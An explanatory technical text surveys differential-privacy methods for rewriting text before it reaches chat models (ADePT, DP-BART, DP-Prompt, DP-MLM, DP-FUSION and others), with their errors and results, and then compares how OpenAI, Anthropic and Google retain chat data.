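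Habernal's counterexample uses the two-dimensional vectors $(\tfrac{2}{3}C,\tfrac{2}{3}C)$ and $(-\tfrac{2}{3}C,-\tfrac{2}{3}C)$. Each has length $0.94C$, so clipping does not change them. The absolute differences between their coordinates add up to $\tfrac{8}{3}C$, which is more than $2C$, and the true bound for this pair is $e^{4\varepsilon/3}$.

The worst case in $n$ dimensions is a vector whose numbers are all $C/\sqrt{n}$, paired with its exact opposite. Each vector has length $C$, and each of the $n$ numbers differs by $2C/\sqrt{n}$, so the sum is

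$$n\cdot\frac{2C}{\sqrt{n}}=2C\sqrt{n}.$$

ADePT's noise was therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. With $n = 1{,}024$, the sum can reach $64C$, and the noise is 32 times too small. A user who chose $\varepsilon = 1$ would expect an observer's odds to change by a factor of at most 2.7, but the real limit would be $e^{32}$, or about 80 trillion. Krishna and colleagues did not state how many dimensions their vectors had. Habernal assumed between 32 and 1,024, which would make the noise between 6 and 32 times too small. In a simulation with 10,000 random vectors, Habernal found that almost no sentences would have the promised protection even at 32 dimensions.

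One can repair the method by clipping the sum of absolute values to $C$ instead of the Euclidean length, or by making the noise $\sqrt{n}$ times larger. For a vector whose numbers are equal in magnitude, both repairs make each number $\varepsilon/(2n)$ times the scale of its noise. Clipping the sum shrinks each number to $C/n$ and leaves the noise scale at $2C/\varepsilon$, while the other repair leaves each number at $C/\sqrt{n}$ and raises the noise scale to $2C\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon$. At $n = 1{,}024$, the ratio is about one two-thousandth for $\varepsilon = 1$ and still only about a half for $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, which helps to explain why later experiments used such large privacy budgets.

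Habernal concluded that the error left ADePT's experimental results unsubstantiated. This is right for the Laplace version, although the mechanism still satisfies DP with a budget of $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Krishna and colleagues got their best results with Gaussian noise, for which Euclidean length is the correct measure. Gaussian noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the DP inequality. Krishna and colleagues reported the noise variance for these results but no ε, so a reader cannot tell how strong the protection was.

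A year later, *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (Habernal, 2022) proposed a practical test for such errors. The test runs a mechanism 10 million times on a vector of zeros and 10 million times on a vector of ones, then guesses the original vector from each output by rounding the noisy numbers and taking a majority vote. If the guesses are right more often than ε allows, the mechanism almost certainly violates its guarantee. A correct Laplace mechanism passed at every size up to 128 dimensions. ADePT's version failed, and its privacy loss grew steeply with the number of dimensions.

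The same paper found a worse mistake in DPText, an earlier autoencoder that releases noisy vectors. DPText's published noise formula requires a random number between −0.5 and 0.5, but the system draws one between 0 and 1. Half of the draws have no valid result, and the other half always give positive noise. A true value of 1 can therefore never produce an output of 0.1. Anyone who sees 0.1 can rule out 1, so the system does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

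### DP-Rewrite and the memorized sentences

Krishna and colleagues had not published their code, so others could check the formula but not the system. This was one reason Igamberdiev and colleagues built DP-Rewrite. The software has three modes. Pre-training mode trains an autoencoder, rewriting mode uses a trained autoencoder to rewrite a dataset with a chosen ε, and downstream mode trains a classifier on the original or rewritten texts and measures its performance. Users can substitute their own datasets, models and measures.

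It includes a version of ADePT with the first of Habernal's repairs, which clips the sentence vector so that its absolute values sum to at most 5. Igamberdiev and colleagues tested it on ATIS, a set of questions about flights with 26 intents, and Snips, a set of commands for a voice assistant with 7 intents. They trained one autoencoder on each set and rewrote each set with both autoencoders. They then trained a classifier to identify intents in the rewritten sentences and tested it on original ones. The scores below are F1 scores averaged across intents, with equal weight for each intent. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned sentences.

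| Rewritten text | Autoencoder trained on | No noise | ε = 1,000 | ε = 100 | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snips | Snips | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Snips | ATIS | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ATIS | ATIS | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ATIS | Snips | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A classifier trained on the original sentences scored 0.95 on Snips and 0.87 on ATIS. Random guessing scores 0.14 on Snips, so at $\varepsilon = 10$ the rewritten commands were useless even when the autoencoder had trained on Snips. The ATIS scores are harder to interpret because they never fall below 0.50, although a classifier that always picks the most common intent scores only 0.13. The paper does not explain the gap.

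Igamberdiev and colleagues suspected that the autoencoder was leaking its training text because of the difference between 0.94 and 0.20 on Snips at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. The scores alone do not prove this, because an autoencoder trained only on questions about flights lacks the vocabulary for most music commands, and it did just as badly without noise. The rewritten sentences are better evidence. When the Snips autoencoder received "what flights leave from phoenix", it wrote "start playing my disney spring", and its training set contains "start playing my disney playlist". The ATIS autoencoder turned a request to play an album into a garbled copy of an ATIS question about how many people fly on a turboprop. The decoder had memorized sentences from its training set and reproduced them with small changes.

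The privacy budget limits only what the output reveals about the sentence that goes into the encoder. The decoder was trained without noise, so its output can also reveal sentences from the training data. If the housing charity trained an autoencoder on its clients' letters and gave it to Brandt, her rewritten prompt could contain a line from another client's letter, whatever the value of ε.

In the original ADePT experiment, the autoencoder was trained on the same sentences it was meant to protect. The decoder had therefore already seen each original sentence, so the post-processing rule did not apply. Correcting the amount of noise could not fix this. The autoencoder has to be trained on public text or with a differentially private method.

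### DP-VAE

DP-VAE, which Weggenmann and four colleagues published in 2022, modifies a variational autoencoder. In an ordinary variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a centre and a spread for each text, and the decoder receives a random point drawn from a Gaussian distribution with that centre and spread. This randomness does not make the network differentially private, because the centres can be any distance apart and a text with a very small spread gets almost no noise. DP-VAE confines all the centres to a ball of fixed radius and uses the same spread for every text.

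Igamberdiev and colleagues thought the paper's results looked "surprisingly good" for the stated level of privacy. They could not check the results because the code was not public and the paper left out important details of the experiments. They wrote that they could neither prove nor refute their suspicions.

*Differential Privacy for Sequential and Directional Data*, Weggenmann's 2023 doctoral thesis, gives some of those details. The tests used film reviews by ten authors, with a ball of radius 3 and a spread of 1, which gives ε of about 34.5 at δ = 10⁻⁶. A sentiment classifier trained on the rewritten reviews was right 86% of the time, but over 80% of the test reviews were positive, so a classifier that always answers "positive" would do about as well. On a measure that corrects for this, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the sentiment score was 0.00, down from 0.47–0.58 for the original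 reviews. The score for identifying the author fell from 0.85–0.89 to 0.16–0.20, even when the attacker trained on rewritten reviews. So DP-VAE hid the authors fairly well, but it also removed the opinions. In one printed sample, "i did think the acting was pretty decent" became "i didn't think the acting was pretty decent".

A second version represents a text as one vector for content and one for the author's style, and adds DP noise only to the style vector. It did better, with a sentiment score of 0.38 to 0.39 and almost the same protection against author identification (0.21 to 0.22). But Weggenmann says that this version does not provably satisfy DP from end to end, because the content vector may also contain information about the author. The thesis does not show whether the 2022 code was correct, but it makes the results less surprising, since of the two versions, only the one without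 the full guarantee kept measurable sentiment.

### DP-BART

*DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2023) replaced ADePT's small network with BART, a larger language model trained to restore damaged text. That seems well suited to a decoder that works from noisy input. The training also used public text, which avoids the leak that DP-Rewrite found.

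BART's encoder output is hard to make private because it is so large. The encoder produces 768 numbers for every token, so a text of 20 tokens has 15,360 numbers that all need noise, compared with 1,024 in their version of ADePT. Clipping BART's vectors by length, as in ADePT, also destroyed the information in them before any noise was added. Training a new BART that could tolerate the clipping would have cost more than an academic group could afford.

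DP-BART instead clips each number separately. Most of BART's numbers lie close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and Igamberdiev and Habernal found that they could clip every number to between −0.1 and 0.1 without losing much. Two texts can then differ by at most 0.2 in each number, so the Euclidean distance between their vectors is at most $0.2\sqrt{n}$, or 24.8 for 15,360 numbers.

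The next step, pruning, makes $n$ smaller. The software permanently sets some of the 768 positions to zero, choosing those with the smallest weights in the decoder, and then trains the model a little more on public text so that it adjusts to the change. After several rounds, 182 positions are left. The zeros are in the same places for every text, so they reveal nothing about the text and need no noise. The maximum distance falls to 12.1, and at $\varepsilon = 500$ the typical size of the noise falls from 0.90 to 0.44. This is still more than four times the largest value any remaining number can have.

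The final version, DP-BART-PR+, has extra training on public text with the noise switched on, so that the decoder gets used to it. Each value of ε needs its own model. These are the F1 scores of classifiers trained on its output:

| Dataset | Original text | ε = 2,500 | ε = 1,000 | ε = 500 | ε = 250 | ε = 100 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
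| Snips | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Film reviews | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Drug reviews | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| ATIS | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on the Amazon reviews and about 0.37 on the drug reviews. So DP-BART preserved the sentiment of product reviews down to $\varepsilon = 250$ and lost it completely at 100, while the rewritten drug reviews were close to useless at every budget. The drug reviews are the most worrying case because they describe people's illnesses in detail and, of the five datasets, are closest to what someone like Brandt would want to protect.

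The repaired ADePT did much worse. Trained on public text, it scored 0.92 on Snips without noise but 0.13 at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. In the DP-Rewrite experiment, an ADePT trained on Snips itself had scored 0.94 at the same $\varepsilon$. Memorized training text may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also used different clipping and noise. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* audited the repaired ADePT and DP-BART in 2026. Even at budgets of 1,000 and above, an attacker who read the output could hardly tell which of two texts had produced it, but the output had also lost much of its usefulness.

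In the sample texts, the rewrites stop making sense as $\varepsilon$ falls. One Amazon customer wrote that something slows a game down a bit but is "totally worth it". At $\varepsilon = 2{,}500$, DP-BART-PR+ paraphrased this well as "The performance of the game is a bit sluggish, but it's worth it". At 500 it wrote "We've all been talking about the game, but this is a bit of", and at 250 "12 years ago today morning morning morning, a 12-". A classifier trained on 1.9 million reviews this garbled can still learn to recognize sentiment, presumably because faint traces of it add up over so many examples, but a chat model that receives only one such text has no usable content to respond to.

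A larger privacy budget does not reliably solve this, because the rewrite can then reproduce the original. At $\varepsilon = 750$, the output repeated the review "The product doesn't work at all." word for word and added a few words. Igamberdiev and Habernal themselves call the guarantee at $\varepsilon = 250$ "a very weak bound". It allows the output to change the odds between two possible originals by a factor of up to $e^{250}$, or about $10^{108}$.

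The experiments also cut every text off after 20 tokens to limit the noise. The cutoff alone reduced the score on film reviews from 0.86 to 0.72. Brandt's prompt would end at "antidepressant" or earlier, so the input would include her name, age and salary but not her request for a letter. Allowing 40 tokens would double $n$ and make the noise 41% larger at the same ε. DP-BART can therefore handle a longer text on a fixed budget by adding more noise, whereas word replacement needs a larger budget.

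Better engineering can reduce the noise, but Igamberdiev and Habernal expect rewritten text to become less useful at budgets near 1 whatever the architecture, because local DP requires any two texts to be hard to tell apart. They suggest comparing a text only with others from the same domain or dataset. If Brandt's prompt had to be indistinguishable only from other tenants' letters to landlords, the software could leave the type of request intact and add noise only to the details. The provider would learn that she is writing to her landlord, which it needs to know anyway. But the strength of the protection would depend on how many such letters there are and how much they differ, and the rewritten prompt would still need to keep her request for two weeks.

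## Language models as private rewriters, 2022 to 2026

DP-BART adds noise to numbers inside a language model, and the decoder generates a sentence from them. From 2022, researchers also tried using the randomness in how language models choose words. Models ordinarily sample their words partly at random, and this sampling satisfies differential privacy with one restriction.

### Temperature sampling

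At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, based on the prompt and on what it has written so far. The software then picks token $j$ with probability

$$p_j=\frac{e^{u_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{u_k/T}},$$

where $u_j$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user sets. A low temperature favours the highest scores, and a high one evens out the probabilities.

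The exponential mechanism gives each candidate a weight of $e^{\varepsilon u/2\Delta}$. The two formulas are identical when $1/T=\varepsilon/2\Delta$, so sampling a token at temperature $T$ has a privacy budget of

$$\varepsilon=\frac{2\Delta}{T}.$$

*The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* made this connection in 2022. $\Delta$ must be finite, so the software has to clip all scores to a fixed range, whose width is $\Delta$. The limits of the range have to come from public text, because limits computed from the private text would reveal something about it.

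If the range is 10 and $T = 1$, each token adds 20 to the privacy budget. If a model on Brandt's laptop paraphrases her prompt in 40 tokens before she sends it, the total is 800, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to $e^{800}$, or about $10^{347}$. To bring the total down to 40, she would need $T = 20$, and the best token would be only 1.6 times as likely as the worst.

As with word replacement, a large vocabulary makes this problem hard to avoid. Suppose one of 50,000 tokens is right and has the top score, and the rest have the bottom score. The right token has a weight of $e^{\varepsilon/2}$ and each of the others has a weight of 1. The model picks the right token 0.3% of the time at $\varepsilon = 10$, 31% at 20, 84% at 25 and 98% at 30. These percentages depend only on $\varepsilon$, not on the clipping range or the temperature. Several tokens are usually acceptable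 in a paraphrase, but even 100 acceptable tokens would lower the budget needed per token by only about 9. A readable paraphrase of 40 tokens is therefore likely to need a total budget of at least several hundred.

Although the privacy loss adds up per output token, the unit of protection is the whole input text, because the choice of each token depends on all of it. The guarantee can cover prompts of different lengths, which word replacement cannot do, as long as the software does not use the length of the original to decide when to stop. For a single secret, however, the bound is much weaker than with word replacement. For an observer who lacks only the name of Brandt's medicine, the limit was $e^3$ with word replacement at a budget of 3, but it is $e^{800}$ with a paraphrase, because the medicine can influence all 40 tokens.

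### Paraphrasing the whole text

Mattern and colleagues built their paraphraser from GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They trained it on pairs of sentences where five human judges all agreed that one sentence implied the other. They then paraphrased the film reviews they had used to test word replacement, at stated budgets of 0.05 to 10 per token. For an attacker trained on paraphrased reviews, the author score fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.66. The sentiment score fell from 0.71 to between 0.40 and 0.43, compared with 0.22 for word replacement with similar protection.

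These results are hard to reconcile with the stated budgets. In the proof, all scores lie between 0 and 1, so at the lowest budget the most likely token would be only 1.05 times as likely as the least likely one, and the output should be a random string of tokens. Yet the paraphrases had a GPT-2 perplexity of 37, compared with 44.5 for the human reviews (lower means more predictable). The paraphrases cannot have come from the mechanism in the proof at that budget. One possible cause is a common software default that limits sampling to the few dozen most likely tokens.

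In *DP-MLM*, Meisenbacher, Chevli and colleagues (2024) noticed a different flaw, which is that the GPT-2 paraphraser rescales the scores using their minimum and maximum. These values depend on the private text and would need their own privacy budget. The team rebuilt the paraphraser with fixed clipping limits and used it to rewrite sentences from film reviews. A classifier trained on the output identified sentiment correctly 59% to 68% of the time at budgets of 10 to 250 per token, compared with 96% for the original sentences.

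Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023) dropped the special training in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*. Their method, DP-Prompt, puts the text into a template that ends with "Paraphrase of the document:", clips the model's token scores and samples each token from the whole vocabulary. They tested it with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and with six open models of up to 7 billion parameters. The texts were film reviews and Yelp business reviews, again by ten authors each.

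When GPT-3.5 paraphrased reviews at a temperature of 1.5, sentiment classifiers did as well on the paraphrases as on the originals. Attackers trained only on original reviews became much worse at identifying authors, but training on paraphrases restored most of their ability. After this training, their F1 score was about 0.89 on film reviews, down from 0.99 without paraphrasing, and about 0.73 on Yelp reviews, down from 0.97.

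These results have no usable ε because OpenAI's interface did not show the scores, so Utpala and colleagues could not clip them. They argue that the scores are bounded anyway because computers store numbers with limited precision, but nobody has stated that bound, so a user cannot know how much protection to expect. They also concede that uploading a document to ChatGPT for paraphrasing defeats the purpose of local DP, because the provider then has the original.

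Running an open model on the sender's device avoids both problems. This table shows the results for film reviews with Flan-T5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, against an attacker trained on paraphrases. In the last two rows, the software did not clip the scores and sampled only from the 40 most likely tokens. Without paraphrasing, this type of attacker scored 0.93.

| Temperature | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
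|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment F1, whole vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Author F1, whole vocabulary | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Sentiment F1, top 40 tokens | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Author F1, top 40 tokens | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

When the author score falls close to guessing (about 0.1), the sentiment score is also close to guessing (about 0.5). Sampling only from the 40 most likely tokens keeps the text more useful but removes the differential privacy (DP) guarantee. If a token is in the top 40 for one prompt but not for another, its probability is zero for the second prompt only, which makes the ratio in the definition of DP infinite. Running DP-Prompt with default settings may therefore produce better text without providing DP.

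Small models of 2026 write much better paraphrases than Flan-T5, but the same formula for $\varepsilon$ applies. In *Just Rewrite It Again*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) measured the scores of a smaller Flan-T5 model on 100 public texts and chose a clipping range from −95 to 8, a width of 103. At $T = 1$, each token therefore adds 206 to $\varepsilon$, and a 40-token paraphrase has an $\varepsilon$ of 8,240. Much of that range is presumably there for tokens the model would hardly ever choose, so it raises $\varepsilon$ without improving the text.

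Even a perfect paraphrase of Brandt's prompt would include her name, her salary and the antidepressant, because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the facts. In one printed example, GPT-3.5 reworded a restaurant review but kept the seared tuna and the prices of the cocktail and the club soda. Utpala and colleagues warn that DP-Prompt may reveal postcodes or bank details, especially in messages and emails.

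### Refilling one word at a time

DP-MLM returns to replacing words one by one but takes context into account. It uses RoBERTa, a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. The software gives RoBERTa the original sentence followed by a copy with one word hidden, clips the model's scores for possible replacements and samples one. It then hides the next word in the copy and repeats. In one example, "The cat sat on the mat" became "The kitten slept on the pillow". With only the copy as input, the result was "A boy sat across the bench".

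Meisenbacher and colleagues measured RoBERTa's scores on 1,000 texts and clipped them to between the mean and four standard deviations above it, so all tokens with below-average scores count as equally bad. They tested budgets of 10 to 250 per token. In this table, the sentiment classifier and the author attacker both trained on rewritten text. The sentiment column covers film-review sentences, and the author column covers 2,500 Yelp reviews by ten people.

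| ε per token | Sentiment accuracy | Author F1 | Rewrite of "Emma and Harriet were attacked yesterday." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96% | 0.87 | |
| 10 | 69% | 0.62 | Andrew and sentence were \$Tournament. |
| 25 | 76% | 0.61 | Stan and Pop were approached by. |
| 50 | 84% | 0.74 | Brian and Harriet were bitten last. |
| 100 | 86% | 0.72 | Jim and Harriet were stabbed by. |
| 250 | 86% | 0.74 | Pat and Harriet were kidnapped yesterday. |

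The samples become readable at about the budget the vocabulary calculation predicts. At $\varepsilon = 50$ and above, one of the two names survives and the event is still an act of violence. Authors remain fairly easy to identify even at $\varepsilon = 10$, where many of the new words are nonsense. This may be because the software leaves stopwords unchanged by default, and people differ in how they use them. Stopword lists usually include "not", which could also explain why sentiment accuracy at $\varepsilon = 10$ is well above chance.

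DP-MLM's privacy guarantee applies to one replaced word at a time, and stopwords have no protection. Like earlier word-replacement methods, DP-MLM keeps the length of the original text. Meisenbacher and colleagues also tried a version that adds and deletes words at random, but in the worst case it adds a word after every original word, which doubles the total privacy budget.

### Replacing statements instead of words

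A text makes fewer statements than it has words, so protecting statements divides the privacy budget among fewer pieces. *Leveraging Semantic Triples for Private Document Generation with Local Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) applies this idea in DP-ST, a method that protects semantic triples. Each triple consists of a subject, a verb and an object, such as "Mark Zuckerberg | founded | Facebook".

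They first collected 13.4 million triples from public web pages and grouped them by meaning into 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 clusters. To rewrite a text, the software extracts its triples and finds the cluster closest to each one. The exponential mechanism then picks a replacement from that cluster, favouring triples with a similar meaning. A Llama model with 1 or 3 billion parameters turns the new triples into prose. This step counts as post-processing because the model does not receive the original text.

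In one example, a customer praised a photo album service for its price, its delivery and the experience of making an album. The software extracted three triples, and the rewritten review, which began "It was a great experience for young person", omitted the price, the delivery and the company's name. A request may lose more than a review, since a sentence such as "Please write to my landlord" has no stated subject and the extractor could miss it.

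The total budgets are much smaller than those of the paraphrasers. For customer reviews averaging 60 words, Meisenbacher and colleagues used about 6, 30 and 59 per review. If a review has three triples, the lowest budget gives each one about 2. A perfect match is then at most 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as the least similar triple in its cluster, so the choice is close to random. Yet the similarity between originals and rewrites, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.57 at the lowest budget and 0.58 at the highest (for the larger Llama model and 200,000 clusters).

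Most of the resemblance must therefore come from the choice of cluster, which the budget does not cover. DP-ST guarantees only that triples in the same cluster are hard to tell apart, so it has the same weakness as CusText with its groups of 20 words. With 200,000 clusters, the average cluster has 67 triples. The software also returns a text unchanged if it finds no triples in it, so a short question could leave the device as written.

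On Yelp reviews, the same version of DP-ST reduced the author score from 0.95 to about 0.3, even for an attacker trained on rewritten text. But the sentiment classifier scored the same at every budget and on DP-BART's meaningless output, which suggests that it labeled every review "positive". The rewritten reviews were fluent but no longer showed whether the customer was satisfied.

### Limiting the noise to sensitive passages

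Much of Brandt's prompt is not secret, but the methods above still spend privacy budget on those parts. *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) first marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into groups such as names, dates and organizations. A local model then paraphrases the text, with a formal limit on how much each group can influence the result. The unit of protection is a group of marked tokens.

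For every new token, the software runs the model on several versions of the text. The public version has no sensitive tokens, and each private version adds back one group. If $p_{\text{pub}}$ and $p_i$ are the resulting probabilities for the next token, the software blends them:

$$q_i=\lambda_i\,p_i+(1-\lambda_i)\,p_{\text{pub}}.$$

It chooses the largest $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 that keeps $q_i$ within a set distance of $p_{\text{pub}}$, then averages the blends for all groups and samples a token. The measure of distance is the Rényi divergence of order 2,

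$$D_2(q\,\|\,p)=\ln\sum_y\frac{q(y)^2}{p(y)},$$

and the limit must hold in both directions.

Suppose the medicine is the only sensitive group and the model has just written "My doctor prescribed an". The model gives "antidepressant" a probability of 1% when the medicine is hidden from it and 90% when it is not. If the limit is 0.1 and all other tokens count as a single alternative, the largest permitted $\lambda$ is 0.036, which raises the probability of "antidepressant" from 1% to only about 4%. For most other tokens, the probabilities with and without the medicine are probably close, and the software can use those computed with the medicine in full. The paraphrase should therefore stay fluent, whereas clipping and a high temperature disturb every token.

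This requires an extra run of the model for each group at every token. The limits also add up as the output grows. Rényi limits convert to ordinary DP with a small failure probability δ. At order 2, the standard conversion adds $\ln(1/\delta)$ to ε, or 13.8 when $\delta = 10^{-6}$, so ε can be large even with a limit of 0.1 per token.

The guarantee does not cover unmarked text, which Thareja and colleagues assume the attacker already knows. They also assume that the marking is complete and that no group reveals anything about another. If Brandt had mentioned her depression elsewhere in the prompt and the software had missed it, hiding the medicine's name would achieve little.

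*DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) looks for indirect identifiers in clinical notes, such as a patient's job, family circumstances or criminal record, which may identify someone in combination. The researchers trained a model to find these details using about 6,200 examples from 100 hospital discharge summaries. DP-MLM then replaces the tokens the model marks and leaves the rest of the note unchanged. The unit of protection is one marked token, and each has a privacy budget of 25 to 100.

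In an invented patient note at $\varepsilon = 25$, applying DP-MLM to the whole text changed "Hypertension" to "Diabetes" and hepatitis C to "Hiv C". Neither a doctor nor a chat model answering a medical question could use such a note. DP-IPI kept both diagnoses and changed a Thanksgiving Day parade to a "Trinity Month march", but it left in the note that the patient's wife was a librarian at a community college and that the patient had spent eight years in prison.

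Baroud and colleagues report that the notes stay almost as useful as the originals and that the risk of re-identification falls. How far it can fall depends on the detector, which found 94% of the indirect identifiers in test notes. But nearly two thirds of these were expressions of time, which are easy to recognize. The detector found only 11 of the 30 descriptions of unusual circumstances, and a missed description stays in the note word for word.

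### Dividing a budget unevenly

DP-IPI is an extreme case of an uneven budget, with a limit on the marked tokens and none on the others. Less extreme divisions are also possible. If word replacement gives each of Brandt's 40 words a budget of 3, the total is 120. Lowering the budget to 1 for each of the five most sensitive words frees 10, enough to raise the other 35 to about 3.3 each without changing the total. For an observer who knows every word except one of those five, the largest possible change in the odds then falls from a factor of 20 to 2.7.

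The rule for dividing the budget can leak information. If the software inspects Brandt's prompt to decide which words are sensitive, the strangest replacements may show where the sensitive words were, and the stated budgets do not account for this. Fixing the positions in advance avoids the problem. For instance, the housing charity could provide a form with a field for medical details and always give that field a small budget.

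Uneven budgets also work poorly when a model reads the whole text before choosing each word. DP-MLM could use a budget of 10 for "antidepressant" and 50 for the next word, but RoBERTa reads "antidepressant" when it replaces either word, so the replacement for the next word could reveal what the low budget was meant to hide. DP-Fusion avoids this by applying each group's own limit to every token of the output. A user can set a strict limit for names and a looser one for dates, and the limit on names still holds when the model is writing about something else.

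### Rewriting a second time

Most of these methods produce rough output, which a sender can repair by post-processing without using more of the privacy budget. Meisenbacher and Matthes rewrote 100,000 public web texts with a DP method and trained a Flan-T5 model to turn the rewrites back into the originals. The sender runs this model on their own rewritten text and releases only the result. A second version of the model was trained further on reviews, the kind of text it would have to repair.

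They tested this on Yelp reviews by ten authors, after a first pass with DP-BART (one budget for the whole text) or DP-Prompt (a budget per token). Each cell gives the F1 score of an attacker trained on rewritten text, followed by the similarity to the original:

| First pass | No second pass | General second pass | Second pass trained on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-BART, ε = 625 | 0.50 / 0.31 | 0.26 / 0.31 | 0.34 / 0.42 |
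| DP-BART, ε = 1,875 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.48 / 0.53 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 137 | 0.19 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 0.18 / 0.38 |
| DP-Prompt, ε = 206 | 0.19 / 0.44 | 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.48 |

The attacker scored 0.95 at identifying who wrote the original reviews, and the most frequent author wrote 17.5% of them. After DP-BART, the second pass cut the attacker's score by roughly a third to a half. The second model replaces odd words and traces of personal style with more typical phrasing, so the attacker never sees them. DP-Prompt's output had little left for the second pass to remove.

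Training on reviews often also made the rewritten text more similar to the original. The model cannot recover what the first pass destroyed, so it fills the gaps with what reviewers usually write. Meisenbacher and Matthes acknowledge that the result may be plausible but false. If the first pass removed "two more weeks" from Brandt's prompt, a model trained on tenants' letters might well write "a month" instead.

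## What chat services learn from plain input and what they keep, 2023 to 2026

Rewriting can remove the one detail that Brandt needs in her letter, so she may well decide to send her prompt as she typed it. Her risk then depends on what the provider can infer from the text, how long it keeps a copy and who can access that copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google address some of these points in their published terms, and their answers differ a good deal between personal accounts and business contracts.

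### A prompt on a personal account

Chat providers receive more than the text of a prompt. According to OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company also collects the IP address, browser type, time of the request and device name, and estimates the device's general location. Under the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google can also take the location from the home or work address in the user's Google Account. Google widens the location to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users before storing it with a chat.

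Software also checks conversations for signs of abuse. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that when its automated systems flag a chat, it keeps the chat for up to two years and the scores the software gave it for up to seven. If the software wrongly flagged Brandt's request for two more weeks, the company could keep the request for up to two years.

These are the main terms for personal accounts, taken from help articles by OpenAI and Anthropic and from the notice by Google:

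| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic deletion of saved chats | No period given | No period given | After 18 months, unless the user changes this |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions | Copies that reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Kept for up to 30 days, no training | No training | Kept for 72 hours, no training |
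| Use of ordinary chats in training | Depends on the user's settings | Only if the user allows it | While the "Keep activity" setting is on |

Where the table gives no period, a saved chat presumably stays until Brandt deletes it. OpenAI's exceptions cover chats it has already separated from the account and chats it must keep for security or legal reasons.

People may read the chat too. OpenAI lists four reasons for letting staff or outside service providers see it: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user with a problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Google says reviewers see "a subset" of chats and gives no number. Turning off "Keep activity" stops reviews meant to improve the service, but reviewers may still see chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Both companies advise people not to type anything they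 would not want a reviewer to see.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. That would do little to hide Brandt's identity, because her prompt begins with her name. The reviewed copy is also no longer linked to her account, so deleting her history does not delete it.

OpenAI (2026) tells users how to opt out of training, which implies that it trains on their chats unless they do. Anthropic gave its users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If they allow training, Anthropic may keep their chats for up to five years with identifying details removed. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but Anthropic does not remove it from training runs already under way or from finished models.

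Chat services apply separate rules to feedback. If Brandt clicks the thumbs-down button because the letter asks for a month, Anthropic keeps the data connected with that click for five years. Google collects up to 24 hours of earlier chats along with the feedback, even with "Keep activity" off, and can keep them for three years.

### Business contracts and zero retention

The housing charity would probably reach the model through an API, which lets its own software send prompts. OpenAI's contract with its customer, rather than its *Privacy Policy*, covers content sent this way. Brandt would not be a party to that contract, so she would depend on the charity to choose good terms and to look after its own copies.

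OpenAI does not train on business data by default, and Google needs the customer's permission to do so, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI still stores API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Anthropic has the same limit for its API, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, with exceptions for legal duties and for chats that break its rules. For its ordinary models, Google Cloud may log prompts when a classifier finds something suspicious, and can keep those logs for up to 90 days. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

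Some customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers after replying. OpenAI's customers need the company's approval for this. Even then, OpenAI may store numbers that the model computed from a prompt, in encrypted form, for up to 24 hours so that it can reuse them. It also keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it.

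On Google's platform, the customer has to switch off several functions itself, including a similar 24-hour cache. If the charity lets the model use Google Search, Google stores the resulting queries for up to three days, and the charity cannot turn this storage off. With Google Maps, Google stores data for 30 days, including the prompt and the answer.

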